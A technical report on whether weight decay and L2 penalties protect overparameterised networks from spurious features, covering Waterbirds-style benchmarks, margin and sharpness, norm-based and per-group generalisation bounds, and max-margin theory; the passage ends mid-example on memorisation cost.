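# Weight decay, sharpness and robustness to spurious features in overparameterised networks

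## Weight decay, margins, sharpness and spurious features: the basic terms

Weight decay shrinks every weight in a neural network by a small fraction at each training step. The closely related L2 penalty adds to the training loss a term proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Both keep the weights small. In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues trace the idea to Tikhonov's 1943 work on ill-posed problems. Engineers now use weight decay to train models ranging from image classifiers to large language models.

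Weight decay is usually used to improve accuracy on new data of the same kind as the training data. A stronger claim is that it also stops a network from relying on spurious features, which are properties of the input that accompany the right answer in the training data without determining it. In a recent version of this claim, *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) hypothesises that weight regularisation either produced most of the benefit of many earlier methods for steering a network away from irrelevant parts of its input or was indispensable to them. In its tests, weight decay strongly affected four such methods and had no effect on a fifth.

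### The Waterbirds task and its relatives

The standard test case is Waterbirds, a set of bird images that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) created for this purpose in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. Each image is labelled waterbird or landbird. They cut each bird out of its photograph along its outline and pasted it onto a new background, either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. A classifier that used only the background would therefore get 95% of the training images right.

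Here the bird is the core feature because it determines the label, even when the data shift. The background is the spurious feature. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) formalises this distinction by splitting the input into a core part $c$ and a spurious part $s$. The label is a function of $c$ alone, perhaps with noise, so $s$ is independent of the label given $c$. Once the bird is identified, the background provides no more information about the label. But $c$ and $s$ are correlated, so a model that identifies the bird imperfectly can still improve its predictions by using the background. This helps on in-distribution test data, which come from the same source as the training data, but hurts on out-of-distribution data in which the correlation is weaker, absent or reversed.

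A group consists of all examples that share one combination of label and spurious feature. Waterbirds has four. Waterbirds over water and landbirds over land are the majority groups, where the spurious feature agrees with the label; the other two are the minority groups. Because minority examples are so few, average accuracy says little about them, and researchers report worst-group accuracy instead:

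$$\text{WGA}(w) = \min_{g}\; P\big(\text{the model with weights } w \text{ is correct} \mid \text{group } g\big).$$

Average accuracy and worst-group accuracy can differ widely. In the 2019 experiments, a conventionally trained network scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group.

Two other datasets have the same structure, one made of photographs and the other of text.

| Dataset | Label | Spurious feature | Training examples | Smallest group |
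|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | water or land background | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds over land (1.2%) |
| CelebA | blond or dark hair | gender | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men (0.9%) |
| MultiNLI | entailment, neutral or contradiction | negation word present or not | 206,175 | 1,521 entailments with a negation word (0.7%) |

CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) reports that 94% of the images labelled "blond" show women. MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The crowd workers who wrote the sentences often used "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing" to produce a contradiction, so these words predict the label "contradiction" but don't guarantee it. Combining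 the three labels with the presence or absence of these words, the spurious feature, gives six groups.

Worst-group accuracy is also easier to measure reliably on Waterbirds than on CelebA or MultiNLI. Sagawa and colleagues could generate as many Waterbirds images as they needed, so in the validation and test sets they split each type of bird evenly between the two backgrounds. They then weighted the groups by their training proportions to calculate average accuracy. For CelebA and MultiNLI, they had to use the rare groups at the sizes found in the data. They concede that choosing a penalty strength by worst-group accuracy would be harder and noisier without a balanced validation set like the one for Waterbirds.

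### L2 penalty and weight decay

Write $L(w)$ for the average training loss of a network with weights $w$. The L2-penalised loss is

$$L_\lambda(w) = L(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2,$$

where $\|w\|^2$ is the sum of squared weights and $\lambda \ge 0$ sets the strength. The gradient of the penalty is $\lambda w$. One step of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ is therefore

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\big(\nabla L(w_t) + \lambda w_t\big) = (1-\eta\lambda)\,w_t - \eta\nabla L(w_t).$$

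The right-hand side is weight decay, which shrinks every weight by the fraction $\eta\lambda$ and then takes an ordinary step on the unpenalised loss. The two methods are identical for plain gradient descent and for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples.

An L2 penalty and weight decay have different effects under Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's step by a running estimate of how large that weight's gradients have been. If the penalty is part of the loss, its gradient $\lambda w$ is divided by this estimate too. If two weights are equal in size but one has typical gradients of 10 and the other 0.1, then for a small $\lambda$ the penalty pulls the second towards zero about a hundred times as hard as the first, whereas weight decay would shrink both by the same fraction.

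Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, proved that no choice of penalty strength makes an L2 penalty equivalent to weight decay under adaptive optimisers such as Adam. If the optimiser multiplies the gradient by a matrix $M_t$, an L2 penalty of strength $\lambda'$ moves the weights by $-\eta\lambda' M_t w_t$, whereas decay at rate $\delta$ moves them by $-\delta w_t$. The two agree for all weights only if $M_t$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, meaning that the optimiser scales the gradient equally for every weight. They proposed AdamW, which applies the decay directly to the weights, separately from the rescaled gradient step. Popular software libraries had been calling the L2 penalty "weight decay", so an older paper that reports weight decay with Adam may well have used the penalty.

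Values of $\lambda$ need the same caution, because papers write the penalty with different constants. Sagawa and colleagues (2019) and Bombari and Mondelli wrote it as $\lambda\|w\|^2$. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) used $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$, as did D'Angelo and colleagues, so the same $\lambda$ gives twice the penalty in the 2019 formula. In Loshchilov and Hutter's basic update (2017), each step shrinks every weight by a fraction $\lambda$, whereas *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives AdamW with a shrinkage of $\eta\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.001, $\lambda = 0.1$ therefore removes a tenth of every weight per step in Loshchilov and Hutter's update and a ten-thousandth in the guide's. The right $\lambda$ also depends on whether the loss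 is summed or averaged over the $n$ training examples, since a summed loss needs a $\lambda$ that is $n$ times larger for the same solution.

Comparing values of $\lambda$ can mislead even within a single paper, because the fraction of each weight lost to decay per step is $\eta\lambda$, which also depends on the learning rate $\eta$. For Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues raised $\lambda$ from the default of 0.0001 to 1.0, a factor of 10,000, but cut the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.00001 to keep training stable. The fraction lost per step therefore grew only a hundredfold. The location of the penalised loss's minimum still depends on $\lambda$ itself.

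### Ways of training when groups are unequal

The default procedure is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which minimises the average loss $\ell$ over all $n$ examples:

$$\min_w\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(w; x_i, y_i).$$

Every example counts equally, so a group with 1% of the examples has about 1% of the say.

Reweighting gives examples from small groups a larger factor. If $\hat p_g$ is the share of group $g$ in the training data and $g_i$ is the group of example $i$, the objective becomes

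$$\min_w\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{\hat p_{g_i}}\,\ell(w; x_i, y_i).$$

Each group now contributes the same total weight. In Waterbirds a waterbird over land gets a factor of about 86.

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the loss of whichever group is currently worst, where $n_g$ is the number of examples in group $g$:

$$\min_w\; \max_{g}\; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(w; x_i, y_i).$$

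In practice the algorithm keeps a weight for each group and raises it while that group's loss is high, so training concentrates on the groups that the network has not yet fitted. Reweighting sets its weights in advance from group sizes, which may not match how hard the groups are to fit. Both methods require group labels for all training examples, but not for test examples.

Last-layer retraining, or Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), is applied after ordinary training. A network with feature extractor $e$ and final linear layer $h$ outputs $h(e(x))$. DFR discards $h$, keeps $e$ fixed and fits a new linear classifier on held-out data with groups of equal size. Izmailov and colleagues use the resulting worst-group accuracy to measure how much information about the core feature the network has stored. In a bird classifier, for example, $e$ may encode the bird quite well even if the original $h$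 bases its predictions on the background.

The networks in this report are overparameterised, meaning they have enough parameters to fit every training example. Once the loss is zero on every example, the average, reweighted and worst-group losses are all zero too, so none of them favours one such solution over another. The optimiser, the starting point and any penalty on the weights then determine which solution training reaches. An overparameterised network can also memorise an example, which means fitting it through details that are peculiar to it and do not help on new examples. For instance, the network may classify all 56 waterbirds over land correctly in training because it has stored some incidental detail of each picture.

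### Margin, norm and sharpness

For two classes with labels $y = \pm 1$, the margin of a training example is

$$\gamma_i = y_i\, f(x_i; w),$$

where $f$ is the network's output score. A positive margin means a correct answer, and a large one means that the score would have to change a lot before the answer flipped. With more than two classes the margin is the score of the right class minus the highest score among the others.

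Taken by itself the number means little. In a network of $D$ layers with ReLU units (which pass positive values on and set negative ones to zero) and no bias terms, doubling all weights multiplies every score by $2^D$ and changes no decision. The normalised margin removes this freedom:

$$\bar\gamma(w) = \frac{\min_i\, y_i f(x_i; w)}{\|w\|^{D}}.$$

The normalised margin is the score of the training example closest to the decision boundary, measured at a fixed size of the weights. Versions differ in the norm they use. *Investigating Generalization by Controlling Normalized Margin* (Farhang, Bernstein and colleagues, 2022) divides by a product of the layers' norms and by the norm of the input. An experiment in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (2017) shows that normalising is necessary, because the raw margins on a standard set of small images looked alike whether the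 network had learned true or random labels.

Small norm and wide margin are two descriptions of one thing, at least for a linear classifier. Among all weight vectors that fit the training data with margin at least 1, the minimum-norm solution is

$$\min_w \|w\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\,(w\cdot x_i) \ge 1 \text{ for all } i.$$

If a linear classifier $w$ is scaled so that its smallest margin on the training data is 1, its normalised margin is $1/\|w\|$, so the smallest norm gives the widest margin. When the classes are linearly separable, the direction of the L2-penalised logistic solution converges to the widest-margin direction as $\lambda$ goes to zero, a result on which Sagawa and colleagues built their 2020 analysis. This is the precise sense in which weight decay widens the margin, and it applies to linear models with a vanishing penalty. For deep networks at ordinary strengths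 of weight decay, the 2017 margin paper found no significant effect on margins.

Sharpness describes the training loss around a solution instead of the scores. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, measure it as

$$S_\rho(w) = \max_{\|\epsilon\| \le \rho} L(w+\epsilon) - L(w),$$

the largest rise in loss that a change of the weights of size at most $\rho$ can cause. A flat minimum is one where this number is low. Other researchers average over random changes in place of the worst one. Near a minimum, and for small $\rho$, the worst-case version depends on the largest curvature of the loss in any direction and the average version on the sum of the curvatures over all directions, so the two can rank networks differently. Both also change under some rescalings of the weights that leave the function untouched.

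### Three arguments for weight decay

The case that weight decay protects against spurious features rests on three arguments, about simplicity, memorisation and flatness.

The simplicity argument is that a network with small weights computes a simpler function, and that a simpler function uses the core feature. *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (2026) supports the first claim with an analysis of two-layer ReLU networks that start from large weights. These networks fit the data quickly. Weight decay then compresses the weights and afterwards turns the neurons towards shared directions. Neurons with a common direction act as one, so a wide network comes to behave like a much narrower one. D'Angelo and colleagues nonetheless doubt that weight decay is useful as a limit on the function, and attribute its benefits to changes in the course of training.

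The half about core features looks weaker, because nothing in the definition of a core feature makes it simple. A patch of blue water may be easier to detect than the shape of a bill. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, study a case in which the label is the exclusive-or of two inputs and the spurious feature is linear. SGD learns the spurious feature first, exponentially fast, and the stronger that feature becomes, the more it holds back learning of the core feature. Their theorem concerns the order of learning, not the effect of a penalty, but it gives a setting in which the simpler feature is the spurious one.

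According to the memorisation argument, an overparameterised network can reach zero training loss by relying on the background for the majority examples and memorising the minority, without using the features of the bird itself. If the penalty is strong enough, memorising adds more to the penalty than it takes off the training loss, so the network has to fit the minority through features that carry over to new images. Sagawa and colleagues argued along these lines in 2019. They said that a strong penalty stops the network from fitting the training data perfectly and narrows the gap between training and test accuracy in every group. The penalty has to be strong because their networks still fitted all the training data at the default setting.

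When weight decay stops a network from fitting every training example, ERM favours misfitting the minority group, because this raises the average loss least. The penalty may therefore need to be combined with reweighting or group DRO. A weak penalty may also make the network rely more on spurious features. Sagawa and colleagues proposed in 2020 that a preference for small norms amounts to a preference for memorising as few examples as possible. If the background predicts the label correctly in 95% of the images, relying on it and memorising the remaining 5% may require a smaller norm than relying on a noisier core feature. A penalty too weak to prevent memorisation could then favour the background.

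According to the flatness argument, weight decay leads to flatter minima, and flatter minima are more robust to a shift in the data. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, describe the intuition that if new data displace the loss surface slightly, a solution in a wide basin still has low loss, while one in a narrow ravine does not. *Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization Bounds via Sharpness* (2024) formalises this with a bound on out-of-distribution error that connects robustness to sharpness. However, Andriushchenko and colleagues found several cases in which sharper solutions did better on shifted data.

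The intuition also assumes that the test loss surface is only slightly displaced from the training loss surface. In Waterbirds, the share of waterbirds that appear over land rises from 5% in the training set to 50% in the test set. For a network that classifies by background, this changes the loss surface so much that a wide basin in the training loss may not have low test loss.

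## What norm-based generalisation bounds promise, overall and for small groups

The memorisation argument depends on a link between the size of the weights and the gap between training and test accuracy. Norm-based generalisation bounds provide this link by capping a classifier's test error at its training error plus a term that grows with the size of its weights and shrinks as the training set grows.

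### The bound for linear classifiers

Training picks a classifier because it fits the data, so part of the fit may be luck, and a more flexible family of classifiers leaves more room for luck. Rademacher complexity measures this flexibility. Give each of the $n$ training inputs a random sign $\epsilon_i = \pm 1$, find the function in the family $\mathcal F$ that matches the signs best, and average over all choices of signs:

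$$\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal F) = \frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb E_\epsilon \sup_{f \in \mathcal F} \sum_{i=1}^n \epsilon_i f(x_i).$$

Take the linear functions $f(x) = w\cdot x$ with $\|w\| \le B$, and inputs of length at most $R$. Then

$$\mathfrak R_n = \frac{B}{n}\,\mathbb E_\epsilon \Big\|\sum_i \epsilon_i x_i\Big\| \;\le\; \frac{B}{n}\sqrt{\sum_i \|x_i\|^2} \;\le\; \frac{BR}{\sqrt n}.$$

The equality holds because, of all vectors of length $B$, the one pointing along the sum has the largest inner product with it. The signs are independent, so products of two different signs average to zero and only the squared lengths of the inputs remain. The number of weights does not appear in the bound, which makes such bounds attractive for overparameterised models.

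To get from scores to errors, replace the count of mistakes with a ramp loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a margin of at least $\gamma$, and falls in a straight line in between. The slope of the ramp is $1/\gamma$, so the loss raises the complexity by a factor of at most $1/\gamma$. A standard inequality, which *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* also takes as its starting point, then gives the following. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the training set, every $w$ with $\|w\| \le B$ satisfies

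$$P(\text{error}) \;\le\; \hat L_\gamma(w) + \frac{2BR}{\gamma\sqrt n} + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Here $\hat L_\gamma$ is the average ramp loss on the training data. The norm term is the norm times the data radius, divided by the margin times $\sqrt n$. The confidence term accounts for the chance that the training set is unrepresentative. Strictly, one must choose $B$ before seeing the data, but using the learned norm loosens the bound by only a logarithmic factor.

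The norm term depends on $B$ and $\gamma$ only through the ratio $B/\gamma$, the inverse of the normalised margin. Weight decay therefore improves the guarantee only if it turns $w$ towards a direction with a larger normalised margin.

### The bound for deep networks

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky proved a bound of the same shape for deep networks in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*. For a ReLU network with weight matrices $A_1, \dots, A_D$ and widest layer $W$, it reads, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

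$$P(\text{error}) \;\lesssim\; \hat L_\gamma + \frac{\|X\|\,R_A}{\gamma\, n}\ln W + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

$$R_A = \Big(\prod_{i=1}^D \|A_i\|_\sigma\Big)\Big(\sum_{i=1}^D \Big(\frac{\|A_i^\top\|_{2,1}}{\|A_i\|_\sigma}\Big)^{2/3}\Big)^{3/2}.$$

- $\|X\|$ is the square root of the summed squared input lengths, so $\|X\|/n$ is the typical input length divided by $\sqrt n$.
- $\|A_i\|_\sigma$, the spectral norm, is the largest factor by which layer $i$ can stretch a vector. The product over layers limits how fast the network's output can change with its input.
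- $\|A_i^\top\|_{2,1}$ adds up the lengths of the weight vectors entering each unit. Divided by the spectral norm, it indicates how widely the layer spreads its weight: the ratio is 1 if a single unit has all of it and $W$ for an identity matrix of size $W$.
- $\gamma$ is the margin, as in the linear case.

The general theorem measures the spread from a reference matrix fixed before training, which the formula above sets to zero. The product of norms normalises the margin, and *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out that the bound would be invalid without this product.

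Weight decay affects this bound only indirectly. It penalises the sum of squared weights, and that sum limits the product of spectral norms to at most $(\|w\|/\sqrt D)^D$, but the actual product can be far smaller. When the three researchers trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the product of spectral norms closely tracked the gap between test and training error during training, but the L2 norm of the weights did not.

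### A background classifier can satisfy the bound

Both bounds require the test data to come from the same distribution as the training data. An invented, simplified version of Waterbirds illustrates this limitation. Each of its 4,795 inputs has two coordinates. The first is a faint bird signal of $\pm 0.1$ that always agrees with the label, and the second is a background signal of $\pm 1$ that agrees with the label in 95% of cases.

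A classifier that uses only the background needs a norm of 1 to reach a margin of 1 on the majority examples. With $\delta = 0.05$, the linear bound caps its error at about 14%. A classifier that uses only the bird needs a norm of 10 for the same margin, and its cap is about 35%. Both caps are correct, because the true in-distribution error rates are 5% and 0%, but the background classifier has the better guarantee despite its higher error. If the test set splits each type of bird evenly between the backgrounds, as the Waterbirds test set does, the bound no longer applies and the background classifier gets half the images wrong.

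### The bound for each group

The remedy is to apply the bound within groups. A change in the share of waterbirds that appear over land leaves the images within that group as they were, so each group still meets the condition that training and test data share a distribution. For all $m$ groups at once,

$$P(\text{error}\mid g) \;\le\; \hat L_{\gamma,g}(w) + \frac{2BR}{\gamma\sqrt{n_g}} + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2m/\delta)}{2n_g}}.$$

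This version does reveal the background classifier's failure, because the classifier's training loss on each minority group is 1. It is also much weaker, because $n_g$ replaces $n$. For the 56 waterbirds over land, $1/\sqrt{n_g}$ is 0.134, about nine times the value of 0.014 for the whole training set of 4,795. It is about eight times the value for the largest group, landbirds over land, which the dataset's proportions imply has roughly 3,500 examples.

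For the smallest group's bound to have the same norm term as the full training set's, the network would need a normalised margin about nine times as wide. A weight decay penalty that is strong enough for average accuracy may therefore be far too weak for a small group. This is probably the best theoretical argument for unusually strong weight decay.

The inequality does not, however, give a useful numerical guarantee for the smallest group. With four groups and $\delta = 0.05$, its confidence term alone is 0.64 for 56 examples, and no penalty can reduce that. A tighter proof could remove part of this term, but the scaling with group size would remain. A strong penalty may also raise $\hat L_{\gamma,g}$ if it stops the network from fitting the group, and then a smaller gap need not mean a smaller test error.

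In 2019 Sagawa and colleagues turned the scaling into a training method. Their group adjustment adds an estimate of each group's gap to its training loss before group DRO picks out the worst group:

$$\min_w \max_g \Big\{ \hat L_g(w) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \Big\}.$$

In this objective $\hat L_g$ is the ordinary training loss on group $g$. The constant $C$ stands in for the model's capacity, as $2BR/\gamma$ does in the linear bound, but it was tuned on validation data instead of calculated. Since $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ does not depend on the weights, it changes only which group counts as the worst. At $C = 2$ it adds 0.27 to the loss of the waterbirds over land and 0.03 to that of the largest group, so training keeps lowering the small group's loss after it has fallen below that of the others. In ERM the same term would only add a constant to the objective, which would not affect training.

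On Waterbirds, $C = 2$ gave the best worst-group validation accuracy, while $C = 4$ favoured the small groups and hurt accuracy on the large ones. The adjustment raised worst-group test accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy by 2.9 points. On CelebA, where $1/\sqrt{n_g}$ is only 0.027 even for the smallest group, the gain was 1.1 points.

Sagawa and colleagues also measured the gaps that the adjustment estimates. In a Waterbirds network trained with group DRO and a strong L2 penalty, training accuracy exceeded test accuracy by 15.4 points in the smallest group and by 1.0 point in the largest. The gap is larger in the smaller group, as the theory suggests. The ratio of about 15 is roughly twice what the inverse square root of group size gives, but this discrepancy matters little, because a bound limits the gaps without predicting them, and a gap one point larger in the largest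 group would halve the ratio.

In their experiments, the gap between worst-group training and test accuracy under group DRO fell from 23.1 points with the default penalty to 12.9 with the strong one. They also lowered the learning rate, so the stronger penalty may not account for all of the narrowing.

### Tests of norm measures on trained networks

The bounds usually exceed 100% error for realistic networks. They could still be useful if networks with smaller norm measures had smaller generalisation gaps. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tested this on 2,187 convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. They tried three values for each of seven settings: batch size, dropout (randomly switching off units during training), learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width. They trained every network until its loss reached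 0.01, so that differences in fit could not explain differences in the gap. Repeats and a second image dataset brought the total to more than 10,000 networks.

They scored each measure with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of network pairs that the measure ranks correctly minus the share it ranks wrongly. A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is chance and $-1$ is a perfect reversal. They also calculated $\tau$ among networks that differed in only one setting, such as weight decay.

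| Measure | $\tau$, all networks | $\tau$, only weight decay differs |
|---|---|---|
| Norm of the weights | 0.073 | 0.124 |
| Spectral bound | −0.537 | −0.073 |
| Distance of the weights from their starting point | −0.263 | −0.669 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.338 |
| Strength of weight decay (stronger predicts a smaller gap) | – | 0.735 |

The spectral bound ranked networks worse than chance. Norms did poorly partly because more dropout usually narrowed the generalisation gap but went with larger norms. The path norm, which combines the products of weights along every route from input to output, did better, and sharpness-based measures did best overall.

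The weight-decay column bears most directly on the claim that decay works by keeping weights small. Stronger decay went with a smaller generalisation gap quite reliably (0.735), but the final weight norm hardly predicted it (0.124). Decay seems to have helped in a way that the final norm does not capture. However, the decay strengths ran only from 0 to 0.0005, so the result may not hold for penalties as strong as those used on Waterbirds.

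Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected to averaging over settings because a good average can hide complete failures. They compared pairs of networks that differed in one respect (learning rate, depth, width, training set size or dataset) and recorded how often each of 24 measures changed in the opposite direction to the generalisation gap. In about 1.6 million comparisons, every measure had at least one pair of settings for which it was wrong with every random seed. Norm measures did better than the others when the learning rate changed. But some measures based on layer norms rose with training set size, although more data generally shrinks the gap. The study did not vary weight decay.

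Dziugaite and colleagues also explain why a norm can predict error without controlling it. For a linear classifier with the widest margin, the learned norm gives a provable bound on the error. Rescaling the weights after training changes the norm but leaves every decision the same. The norm was informative only because the data and the training rule together produced it, so a penalty that forces the norm down need not lower the error.

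More recent work has not removed the doubt. *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile* (2025) compares measures based on norms, margins and flatness across three network architectures and two image datasets.

### The objection to uniform convergence, and two replies

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, argued that these bounds have a more basic problem than loose constants. They trained five-layer networks on handwritten digits with a batch size of 1 and increased the number of training examples $n$. Test error fell as $n^{-0.43}$, but the product of spectral norms grew in proportion to $n$, and the bounds built on it grew at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$. More data therefore made the guarantee worse, though the problem was less severe with larger batches.

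They traced the failure to uniform convergence, the technique behind the bounds above, which limits the gap for every classifier in a set at once. Their simplest counterexample is a linear classifier whose inputs have a few informative coordinates and very many that are pure noise. One gradient step from zero aligns the informative weights with the label and stores the summed noise of all the training examples in the remaining weights. On a training example, the informative part contributes 4 to the margin and the stored noise about 32. On a new example, the noise contribution nearly cancels, so the classifier does well. But its norm grows as $\sqrt n$ while the margin stays constant, so the norm term of the linear bound never shrinks.

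Choosing the set of classifiers more carefully does not help. Suppose it contains only classifiers that training could produce, all with test error below some small $\varepsilon$. If we reverse the noise in every training example, the new dataset is as probable as the original, but the classifier trained on the original gets every example wrong, since the noise now contributes about $-32$ against the signal's 4. A two-sided bound that covers such pairs of classifier and dataset must allow a gap of at least $1-\varepsilon$ between training and test error. Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a wide ReLU network trained to separate two concentric spheres. Their results leave open whether uniform convergence works for training with explicit weight decay, as they note.

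In *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019) accept that uniform convergence fails when applied directly to the learned classifier. They instead apply it to a surrogate and separately bound the difference between the surrogate and the classifier. In overparameterised linear regression, their surrogate is the minimum-norm solution on the same data with the label noise removed. This gives a useful bound on the error, though uniform convergence then provides only part of the explanation.

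The other reply keeps the norm at the centre. Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, consider only predictors with zero training error, which excludes the pairings that defeat the two-sided bound. For linear regression on Gaussian inputs with covariance $\Sigma$, they prove that, with high probability, every such predictor of norm at most $B$ has

$$\text{expected squared test error} \;\le\; (1+o(1))\,\frac{B^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)}{n},$$

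provided $B$ is at least the norm of the true coefficients. $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)$ is the average squared length of an input, so norm, data size and $\sqrt n$ enter in the same combination as in the linear margin bound, here squared. The bound is tight enough to show that the minimum-norm solution can approach the best possible error even while fitting noisy labels, and it covers other solutions of nearly minimal norm too. Koehler and colleagues leave the extension beyond Gaussian data open. Their theorem also requires a perfect fit to the training data, which is exactly what the strong penalties on Waterbirds and CelebA prevented.

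## Theory of separable data: which feature the smallest-norm classifier uses

A norm-based bound holds for every classifier of a given norm, whichever feature it uses. For linear classifiers on separable data (data that at least one linear classifier fits without error), researchers have also worked out when the smallest-norm fit relies on the spurious feature. This depends largely on how many training examples the classifier would have to memorise using each feature.

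### Why a vanishing penalty gives the maximum margin

The logistic loss of a training example with margin $m$ is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$. On separable data, scaling up the weights $w$ of a perfect classifier lowers the loss of every example, so the unpenalised loss has no minimum at any finite $w$. Adding an L2 penalty of any strength $\lambda > 0$ creates a finite minimum, whose norm grows without limit as $\lambda$ approaches zero.

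To find its direction, write $w = Ru$, where $u$ has length 1, and let $\gamma(u)$ be the smallest margin that $u$ achieves on the $n$ training examples. If $\gamma(u)$ is positive, the average loss satisfies

$$\frac{1}{2n}\,e^{-R\gamma(u)} \;\le\; L(Ru) \;\le\; e^{-R\gamma(u)}.$$

The penalty depends only on $R$, so at a given $R$ the best direction is the one with the lowest loss. For large $R$ this is the direction with the largest $\gamma(u)$. At $R = 1{,}000$, raising $\gamma$ from 0.10 to 0.11 divides both bounds by about 22,000, which is more than the factor of $2n$ that separates them for a training set the size of Waterbirds. So as $R$ grows, the direction of the penalised solution approaches the maximum-margin direction, as Rosset, Zhu and Hastie showed in 2004.

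Reweighting does not change the limit. For large margins the loss is close to $e^{-m}$, and multiplying it by a factor $c$ gives

$$c\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \ln c)}.$$

The factor of 86 that reweighting gives to a waterbird on a land background therefore has the same effect as reducing its margin by $\ln 86$, or about 4.5. This reduction matters a great deal if the margins are around 5 but hardly at all if they are around 500. As $\lambda$ goes to zero, the margins grow without limit, so ERM and reweighting converge to the same classifier. Group DRO also converges to it, because the average loss of the worst group satisfies bounds of the same form.

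Removing the penalty does not help either, because gradient descent on the unpenalised logistic loss also converges to the maximum-margin direction, though very slowly, as Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. In the version of the theorem that *Deep learning* (2021) gives, the weights after $t$ steps are $\hat\theta \ln t$ plus a remainder, where $\hat\theta$ is the maximum-margin solution. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a late phase of training in which the norm keeps increasing while the direction slowly rotates. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, showed that the result holds for a large family of losses whose tails, like that of the logistic loss, fall faster than any polynomial, but fails for heavier tails.

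A very weak penalty and no penalty at all thus lead to the same classifier, with or without reweighting. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, had found in experiments on deep networks that reweighting made a difference early in training, but that the difference faded over later epochs if the network could separate the training data. An L2 penalty restored some of the effect, as did batch normalisation (rescaling a layer's outputs within each batch), but dropout did not. Based on the formula above, the penalty may help because it keeps margins small enough for $\ln c$ to matter. Byrd and Lipton were uneasy about this remedy because practitioners have no way to know how much penalty produces the intended weighting. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later gave a formal account of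 the fading effect.

*On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) combines this convergence with margin bounds to explain why unpenalised training generalises, but a bound on average error only weakly limits the error on a small group.

### Memorisation and its cost in norm

Sagawa and colleagues analysed a linear model in 2020 with three kinds of input. The core feature is a single number with mean $y$, the label, and variance $\sigma_{\text{core}}^2$. The spurious feature is a single number with mean $a$ and variance $\sigma_{\text{spu}}^2$, where the attribute $a = \pm 1$ equals $y$ in the majority groups and $-y$ in the minority groups. The remaining $N$ inputs are noise, each with mean 0 and variance $\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2/N$.

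The noise inputs make memorisation possible. When $N$ is large, the noise vector of each example has a squared length close to $\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$. The inner product of two different noise vectors is typically only about $\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2/\sqrt N$, so the vectors are nearly orthogonal. One can write the noise part of the weights as a sum over the training examples,

$$w_{\text{noise}} = \sum_i \alpha_i\, x_{\text{noise}}^{(i)}.$$

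The term for example $i$ changes the score of that example by about $\alpha_i \sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$ and leaves the scores of all other training and test examples almost unchanged. A large $|\alpha_i|$ therefore means that the classifier has memorised example $i$. Raising the margin of an example by an amount $m$ in this way requires $|\alpha_i| = m/\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$ and adds

$$\alpha_i^2\,\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2 = \frac{m^2}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}$$

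to the squared norm. The total cost of memorisation is thus roughly proportional to the number of memorised examples.

Suppose there are 100 training examples whose noise vectors are orthogonal and each have squared length 10. The core and spurious features each take the values $\pm 1$. The spurious feature disagrees with the label on 10 minority examples, and the core feature is noisy and disagrees with it on 20. The classifier must give every example a margin of at least 1.

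- With a weight of 1 on the spurious feature and none on the core feature, the majority examples have a margin of exactly 1. Each minority example has a margin of $-1$ and needs 2 more from its noise vector, at a cost of $4/10$. The squared norm is $1 + 10 \times 0.4 = 5$.
- With a weight of 1 on the core feature and none on the spurious feature, the classifier has to memorise 20 examples. The squared norm is $1 + 20 \times 0.4 = 9$.

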